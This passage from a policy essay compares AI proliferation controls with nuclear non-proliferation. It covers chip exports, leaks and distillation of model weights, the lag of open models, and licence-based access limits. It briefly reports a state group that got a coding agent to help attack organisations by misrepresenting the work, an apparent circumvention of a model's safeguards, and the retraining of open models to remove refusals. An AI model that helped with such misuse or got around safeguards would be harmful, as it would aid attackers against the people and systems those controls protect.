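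American licensing decisions could change these ratios faster than smuggling has. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for the Chinese market, it would gain less than four times as much as China. The 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to China in the six months to May 2026 would by themselves have more than doubled the total computing power that ChinaTalk estimated China had.

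## How do AI models and their weights spread?

Anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy the file almost for free, whereas chips have to be shipped. The owner still has the original and may not know that a copy exists. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that a developer that publishes its weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model, and that users can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

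Restraint is therefore harder to organise than in a market for goods. Suppliers sell enrichment plants to one buyer at a time, but a published model is available to everyone at once, including buyers its developer would have refused. The "best-shot" rule described earlier applies strongly here, because the best model that anyone publishes sets the level of capability available to everyone.

### What a holder still needs

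The first limit is compute. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at eight bits each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs 35 of them just to load the model, and many more to serve many people. A ministry or a criminal group could rent 35. A country that wanted to use the model in all its offices and factories would need far more, and would again depend on whoever supplies the chips. Smaller models need much less compute. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards trail the frontier by a year or less.

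Skill is also a limit, though a weaker one. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a coding agent from the American developer Anthropic to attack about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, reports that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. But people had to build the system that directed it and check its findings, some of which were invented. The group did this without the weights, by using a commercial model and misrepresenting the purpose of the work.

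Finally, a downloaded model stays as it was when released while newer ones overtake it. This matters a great deal to a company or state whose rivals use better models, but less to someone who wants to do a specific task that the old model can already do.

### Leaks, staff and published research

Weights can also spread without their owner's consent. An intruder or an employee might copy the file, and would need to succeed only once. Copying several terabytes unnoticed is harder than copying a document, but the owner still has the original, so some thefts may never be discovered. A leak can also make weights as widely available as a public release would. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

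Stolen weights give a rival one model, but experienced staff can help it build the next. Engineers who change employers know which experiments failed, and developers seldom publish that information. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. If more of them work in other countries, more of this knowledge will be held outside the United States.

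Published research spreads more slowly than model weights, but anyone can read it. A paper that explains a cheaper training method saves other developers the cost of discovering it, though they still need chips and data to use it. Chinese developers publish their methods as well as their weights, so American companies also benefit.

### Distillation

A developer can distil a rival's model without access to its weights. The developer sends the model a large number of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar output. It needs a capable model to start from and the compute to train it, and it can copy only abilities that show up in the answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling someone else's model against the owner's terms is disputed.

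In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and that Chinese firms were using third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

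In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three already accused. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Anthropic also extended its list to seven laboratories that month and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News.

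The public reply to the 2026 accusations seems to have come mainly from the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that it rejected them and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese AI. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge in 2025, when it told the referees of its *Nature* paper that its R1 model had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI, though its web data would have included some text written by other AI models. The American agencies now say DeepSeek ran organised campaigns to train R1 and V3, the model R1 is built on. The two accounts can't both be fully right, and neither side has published enough for outsiders to judge between them.

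The agencies also call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The published figures don't establish this because, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, they don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. The number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried. Measuring how much distillation helped would require training the same model with and without the copied answers.

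Even if the accusations are accurate, distillation is hard to stop. A company can block a suspicious account, but Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. American developers have also trained models on the output of foreign ones. The South China Morning Post, cited in the same article, reports that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

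### Who publishes the best open models?

In late 2026 the leading open-weight developers were mostly Chinese: Z.ai with GLM-5.3, Moonshot with Kimi K3, DeepSeek with V4-Pro and Alibaba with Qwen. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Meta once led this field, but its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, is available only through Meta's servers. Google still publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, and OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025.

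The United States therefore can't stop the spread of capable models by persuading its own companies to keep their weights private. In the earlier theory's terms, the Chinese developers are suppliers outside the cartel, and they give their weights away for free. They may do this to win users they couldn't otherwise reach, or to hurt competitors who charge for their models. Either reason could disappear if one of the Chinese developers took a clear lead.

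American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a November report by two House committees. The committees report that in August, 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. The committees warn that the OpenRouter figures could greatly understate Chinese use, since they miss companies that run the models on their own machines. But the figures also miss customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they aren't a reliable guide to the whole market.

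The committees fear that the United States will become dependent on China. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever the Chinese government does, so that government has less influence over the company than the United States has over a customer of Claude. However, Woodward and Rogoyski note that China has its own export controls and might restrict future models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack China's interests. Countries that rely on Chinese models to protect themselves from American pressure can therefore be sure of keeping only the models they already have.

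### How far behind are open models?

The two best-known estimates put open-weight models several months behind the best closed ones, but they measure different things.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
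| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The two dates were four months apart on average. This standard is generous to open models, because one counted as level with an older leader if it scored higher in as few as 5 per cent of recalculations from random samples of the test results. When the open model had to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

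Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, still below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag than the headline figure, because it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to do well on public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but it warns that the outside companies that host open models for private tests may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

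AISI measured cyber skills directly by giving models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and having them attack simulated company networks from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

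The gap may no longer be closing. AISI's comparison ends with models from February 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 in July, it solved 32 per cent of an exploit-writing benchmark, against about 76 per cent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so on about half the tasks.

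A model can be well behind the leading models and still do harm. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind them on cyber tasks in October 2026, when Epoch AI reported that it had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### How much of the lag comes from chip controls?

Chinese developers have far less compute than their American rivals, partly because of the chip controls. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). American companies can also raise much more money, so some of this gap would exist without the controls.

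The larger puzzle is why such a big difference in compute produces such a small lag. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's budget and that its budget grows at the faster of those rates. It would take

log 10 ÷ log 3.5 = 1.8 years

to afford what the leader spends today. The measured lag is a third of that or less. Followers must be making up most of the difference by other means, such as cheaper methods, published research and distillation.

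The same pattern holds for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵, eleven times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower.

Open models can also lag for reasons unrelated to chips. A company that sells access to its best model has little reason to give away an equally good one. OpenAI faced no export controls on chips, yet gpt-oss-120b, the open model it published in August 2025, scored 9 points below GPT-5, the closed model it released two days later.

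A comparison between countries is therefore more useful than one between open and closed models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The controls account for the whole gap if China would have caught up without them, but for less of it if having less money or starting late would have kept China behind anyway. It seems plausible that they account for a few months, but this is a guess, because nobody has observed what would have happened without them.

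The lag also reflects controls that were partly evaded. If four Chinese developers used Blackwell chips for their latest models, as Will DePue claims, tighter enforcement might have kept them further behind. The lag in the best model doesn't measure how many people a country can serve with it, and a shortage of chips probably hurts that capacity more than it hurts the model's quality.

### Restricted access at the frontier

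The newest models come from a much more concentrated market. Epoch AI finds that the United States has developed every frontier model since 2023, and only a few companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. These companies keep the weights on their own servers or those of cloud partners, so they can choose their customers and cut them off.

In 2026 AI developers began to restrict access to models that are unusually good at hacking. Anthropic reported that a preview of its Mythos model had found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and the company limited who could use the model. Such limits are meant to let defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar models. Defenders have roughly four to seven months to do this if open models catch up in that time.

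On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use Mythos or the more widely sold Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski report that someone had apparently found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Foreign customers got Fable back on 1 July, with stricter safeguards.

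A government had shown that it could withdraw a model worldwide within days, which is impossible with published weights and slow with chips. It had also shown its allies that their access was insecure. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Restricting models can also hold back defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to investigate using commercial AI models, but they blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*.

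### Do governments control weights or access?

By December 2026 the United States had no general export control on model weights. The framework of January 2025 had created one for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the control exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less compute than the largest published one. A large enough open release from China would therefore have freed American closed models from the control. BIS believed that no existing model met the definition, and it repealed the framework in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

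The threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also have missed most of the models that worry US policymakers. Training Kimi K2.5 took about 6 per cent of that number, and training GPT-5 may have taken only two-thirds of it.

The remaining controls are on access, case by case. The government based the June letters on general powers in a 2018 export law, and it could send similar ones to other companies. The November rule adds an indirect control. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also required when a data centre above the size limit uses its chips to train or supply models for Chinese customers.

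The legal basis for such measures is uncertain. The November rule departs from BIS's old advice on rented computing power, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had earlier asked Congress for authority over remote access. The June letters are open to a related doubt, because a customer who types a question into Claude receives an answer but no software. A company that depends on government goodwill may comply with such measures rather than challenge them in court.

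A voluntary White House framework for reviewing new models covers the cyber risks of some closed frontier models but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Proposals against Chinese models

By late November 2026, American officials had discussed many ways to discourage the use of Chinese models but had restricted little. In July they were considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories, security warnings, and legal liability for American companies that host the models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. The White House reportedly preferred banning particular models to a general ban. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to *Reported US plan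 to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed* in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

The Trump administration's latest idea is to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report published by the Hindustan Times, describes disclosure as a way to avoid new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It adds that officials had not yet punished any Chinese AI company, although the Treasury Secretary had threatened sanctions over distillation.

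American companies are divided over restrictions on AI models, sometimes internally. Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell signed a letter in July defending open weights, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed a letter against regulating open weights. But according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both lose business to Chinese models, were privately lobbying for restrictions on them.

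These proposals might reduce American dependence on Chinese technology, or protect users from hidden flaws, though Uren finds the House committees vague about what the flaws are. The proposals would do little to stop the capability from spreading, because a company in Brazil or a hacker in the United States could still download Kimi K3. The committees also want the United States to support American open models, which Uren thinks is their best idea. That would give American companies a domestic alternative, but it would also add to the number of capable models whose weights are in circulation.

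### The encryption precedent

The usual precedent for controlling software is encryption. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to keep secure communications from adversaries. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed. Knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, companies complained about lost sales, and the government had lifted most of the restrictions by 2000. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP reached other countries soon after he released it in 1991. Supporters later exported its source code as printed books, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages.

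The precedent of encryption export controls fits published weights well. In both cases anyone can copy the software at almost no cost, foreign developers offer their own versions, and a rule that binds only American companies mostly takes customers away from them. But the encryption controls did not fail completely. For years American companies sold foreigners web browsers with 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. The controls did not stop determined users from getting the encryption program PGP, but they left many ordinary users with weak protection.

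Closed models differ from encryption software in ways that make control easier. A good mathematician could write an encryption program and run it on a home computer, whereas training a frontier model takes a large company and a data centre. Strong encryption also stays useful for decades, while an AI model falls behind within months. A rival that steals a model will therefore soon need another, and a short delay is worth more to the state that imposes it than it would be with encryption. There is no example from the 1990s of a government trying to control software that its makers kept on their own servers.

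Woodward and Rogoyski suggest satellite navigation as a closer parallel for restricted access. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, spent tens of billions of dollars and many years building their own systems. But a foreign customer who lost access to Fable in June 2026 had a weaker substitute almost at once, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same month.

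## How far does the comparison between nuclear supply and AI supply hold?

People who want governments to control AI chips often cite nuclear material as a precedent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that states which secured uranium could limit the spread of the bomb, and that AI chips now have similar strategic importance. They want governments to know where advanced chips are and to keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

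*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large numbers of advanced chips only to states that met the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Belfield compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, since both need a scarce input and large sites that outsiders can detect. He argues that chips may even be easier to control, because fewer companies make them.

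Critics of the analogy object that governments do not agree on the dangers of AI the way they did on those of nuclear weapons, and that AI is software rather than a physical material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, replies that many uses of the analogy don't depend on a close likeness, and that the differences can be instructive too. This is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but a plan to control chips as governments control uranium does depend on a likeness, because it assumes a few suppliers can keep the input scarce.

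### What Belfield's count compares

Belfield writes that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one. Elsewhere in the paper he puts the chip figure at one to three.

Belfield credits the nuclear figure to "Doyle 2019", which is missing from his references. He probably means a 2019 book on nuclear safeguards edited by James Doyle, which is listed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), a paper Belfield co-wrote. The range may not cover the whole list of controlled goods. Viski and Stewart (2018), in *The Changing Architecture of Nuclear Trade*, said that no comprehensive study had yet established how widely manufacturers produce these goods, and their own research covered 26 technologies. An earlier count, King's College London's *Commercial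 producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (2016), covered only some of the goods and only producers in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

A larger problem is that the count covers dual-use goods, such as machine tools, and does not measure the supply of fissile material. Belfield nevertheless uses it to argue that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. The dual-use goods come under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023). Pacific Northwest National Lab's *The Power of Integrators, Financiers, and Insurers to Reduce Proliferation Risks* distinguishes them from items designed specifically for nuclear use, such as reactors, centrifuges and fissile material.

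Enrichment is a better comparison. The chip figures below come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, except the index for AI chips, which is the square of the leading firm's share.

| Step | Leading firms | Herfindahl-Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Four, with nearly all capacity | 3,161 |
| Chip design software | Three, with 74 per cent | 2,030 |
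| High-bandwidth memory | Three, with the whole market | 4,174 |
| AI chips | One, with about 86 per cent | At least 7,396 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | One, with about 90 per cent | 8,100 |

Belfield is therefore right about some steps, but enrichment is more concentrated than chip design software. Only the most advanced lithography machines come from a single company. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names several leading suppliers of design software, silicon wafers and chipmaking equipment. It adds that the equipment makers' products complement one another and are not interchangeable. A factory needs machines from several of them, so a refusal by one can hold up production even though the equipment market has many sellers.

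Belfield also says that the companies at these steps are all in the United States or allied countries, and that this seems unlikely to change for the foreseeable future. This is still true for the best chips. But Huawei now designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, so a buyer willing to accept weaker chips has a possible supplier outside the United States and its allies.

### Which differences matter?

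| | Cost of copying | Difficulty of entry | Ease of detection | Obsolescence | Civilian demand | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | High, since every kilogram needs enriching | High | Good at inspected plants | None | Reactors | Plutonium |
| Centrifuge technology | Low for designs, higher for machines | Moderate for simple machines | Poor if a state imports nothing | Very slow | A few enrichment companies | Reprocessing |
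| Armed drones | Low for small ones | Low for small ones, high for large | Good once in use | Several years | Large for many of the parts | Many sellers; home production |
| AI chips | High, since each needs factory capacity | Very high | Good at the factory, poor after sale | A few years | Very large | Renting, smuggling, weaker chips |
| Model weights | Almost none | Very high to train, low to download | Poor | Months | Very large | Open-weight models, distillation |

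Model weights are harder to account for than nuclear material because they can be copied. Nuclear inspectors compare the amount of material a plant should have with the amount it has, and a shortfall may mean that someone has diverted material. Copying a model's weights leaves no shortfall. Belfield suggests that a joint project could train models and send the weights to licensed organisations, much as an enrichment plant sends fuel to power stations. But a licensed organisation could copy the weights any number of times, while a reactor uses up its fuel.

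Belfield answers the objection that AI is intangible by arguing that, although the finished model is intangible, training it takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. This is a good reason to control chips before training, but it gives a government little help once somebody has published or stolen the trained model.

Chip suppliers have more power over their buyers than sellers of bomb material do, because chips become obsolete. Highly enriched uranium bought in 1980 would still work in a bomb today, so a buyer whose supplier stopped selling could still use what it had. Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile in this way, because a developer that wants to compete with the leaders has to keep buying new ones. The threat to stop selling chips therefore remains effective, except against a buyer whose aims are limited enough to achieve with old ones.

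### When the buyer is a rival great power

*The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls* (2023), a report from CISSM at the University of Maryland, distinguishes two kinds of export control. Under "suppliers against seekers", the states that have a dangerous technology decide together what is safe to sell and what to withhold. Under "allies versus adversaries", a state uses technology transfers to strengthen its friends relative to its potential enemies.

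The Nuclear Suppliers Group mainly shows suppliers acting against seekers, since neither superpower used its rules to try to take the bomb away from the other. American chip controls, by contrast, mainly target China, which has the money and engineers to become a supplier itself. A closer precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted strategic exports to the Soviet bloc until 1994. Belfield mentions CoCom in a footnote but takes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as his main model.

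A great power that is refused supplies can respond in ways that most would-be nuclear states could not. China has already used its control of rare earths to win concessions, and it can pay for a chip industry that loses money for years. If that industry ever produces more than China needs, China would have commercial and political reasons to sell to countries that the United States refuses to supply. US export controls would then have helped create the kind of outside supplier that weakens a cartel. For now, Huawei has too little memory to supply many foreign buyers.

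Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using non-proliferation only against rogue actors. They propose deterrence for rival great powers, with each state threatening to sabotage any project that might give another complete dominance. Chip controls would then serve an interest that the United States and China share, much as the superpowers shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, so an agreement between them would cover most of it.

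But the United States would be asking China to help restrict a trade from which China is partly excluded. The superpowers did not face this difficulty in 1975, because both already had the bomb. Belfield expects an international AI agency would probably begin with American allies and without China. He argues that, unlike the present controls, the agreement he proposes would at least give China a way to regain access to chips if others could verify its assurances. China would still have to trust its main rival not to change the conditions later.

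Controls against rogue actors would also have to cover very small numbers of chips. A group could run Kimi K3 on 35 H100s, and chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. A registry that might show a government's purchase of a hundred thousand chips could easily miss a rented cabinet of 35.

### No critical amount

A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material. The IAEA therefore plans inspections around a "significant quantity", which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. AI has no equivalent minimum, because more computing power usually improves a model gradually.

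Chip controls can tolerate more leakage than nuclear controls. Somebody may be able to build a bomb with 25 kilograms of missing uranium-235, whereas a thousand missing chips let the buyer do somewhat more of what it could do already. Belfield thinks random audits would probably catch enough diversion, since anyone training a leading model needs a great many chips. Estimates of smuggling into China suggest that leaky controls can still preserve a lead.

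Without a natural threshold, however, governments have to invent one, and it soon goes out of date. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that this number is fixed, while the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Each year more models exceed the threshold, including some no longer near the frontier. Better training methods also let developers match older models while staying below the threshold.

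The second effect matters more for the spread of dangerous abilities. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. The paper measured performance by how well models predict text, so the rate may differ for a practical skill such as hacking.

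The American rule of November 2026 shows what such a rate could do to a limit. It lets a data centre provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 758 H100s without a licence, enough to repeat GPT-4's training in about two years. At one halving every eight months, the 44 months between GPT-4's release and the new rule would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of

2^(44/8) = 45.

The same chips could then train a model as good as GPT-4 in 16 days. At the slow end of the range, with a halving every 14 months, they would need about 12 weeks. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has never fallen nearly this fast.

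A similar calculation shows how long refusal might keep a state from a particular ability. Suppose that it has a tenth of the compute needed today. If it gets no more chips and the requirement halves every eight months, it will have enough after

8 × log₂ 10 = 27 months.

If the state's supply of chips also doubles every year, the wait falls to 16 months. It could be shorter if the state can download an open-weight model or distil another developer's model.

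The leader benefits from better methods too. A country with ten times its rival's compute still has ten times as much after both adopt a more efficient method, and it can use the compute it saves to train a better model. Falling compute needs therefore weaken a policy of staying ahead of China less than they weaken a policy of keeping a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, away from everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues want the second kind of policy for rogue actors, and their comparison with uranium is weakest there. A government could still use the delay from such a policy to prepare defences.

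Belfield accepts that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training across distant sites. Ansari counts both among the main threats to controlling AI through chips. Belfield bases his case on the expectation that the most capable models will keep needing more compute, so that few organisations can train them. He may be right about those models, but the same may not be true of older capabilities that are still dangerous.

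### Civilian use and inspections

Suppliers that refuse to export lose civilian sales, and civilian demand is far wider for AI chips than for nuclear technology. Banks, hospitals, universities and film studios all use AI chips. Builders have started work on only 33 exported power reactors since 2000, whereas Nvidia alone expected to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026.

Civilian use also makes agreements harder to verify. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain why states agree to limit some technologies and not others. They look at how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how far the technology is integrated into the wider economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when the uses look alike, and that access may reveal other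 secrets to a rival when the technology is highly integrated. Agreement is hardest when both conditions hold, because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would expose too much.

Uranium enrichment does fairly well on both counts. Inspectors can measure whether a plant is enriching uranium to 5 per cent or 90 per cent, and they can visit a small number of specialised sites without seeing much of the rest of the economy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and it finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

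Military use of AI chips is hard to identify because the same chips can train a medical model or one that finds weaknesses in a power grid, and a single data centre may serve companies, ministries and the armed forces. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Power use can reveal a large computing site, but it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Neither method shows what a model is for. Companies may resist closer inspection. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets.

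Advocates of controls reply that inspectors could leave most computing alone. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the most advanced data-centre chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls would not directly affect phones or ordinary computers. This is a better reply to concerns about the number of devices than to concerns about civilian demand, because many people use AI services that run on those few chips.

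Advocates also want to begin inspections at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 factories matter for AI chips. It favours tracking chips from production over watching data centres, because a state might build data centres in secret or divide training among several of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes monitoring production as quite feasible despite China's emerging chip industry. It recommends tighter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips, because a country could build up a chip industry while in the agreement and then leave. Nuclear exporters restrict enrichment plants more than reactor fuel for much the same reason.

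Monitoring factories would not account for chips already sold. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips that buyers already have. This problem would gradually shrink for frontier training as the untracked chips became outdated, but falling compute needs would keep some of them useful for longer.

Better hardware might let inspectors check how owners use their chips without seeing the owners' secrets. Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends a chip a coded challenge and learns from the reply only whether the chip is busy. More ambitious designs would count a chip's operations or prove that a training run followed the rules. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that counting operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and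 another four years to become widespread, which is between late 2031 and early 2034 if counted from his April 2026 article. He warns that chip production may not stay concentrated long enough for governments to use such mechanisms. Epoch AI expects China to be making much more of its own high-bandwidth memory by 2028.
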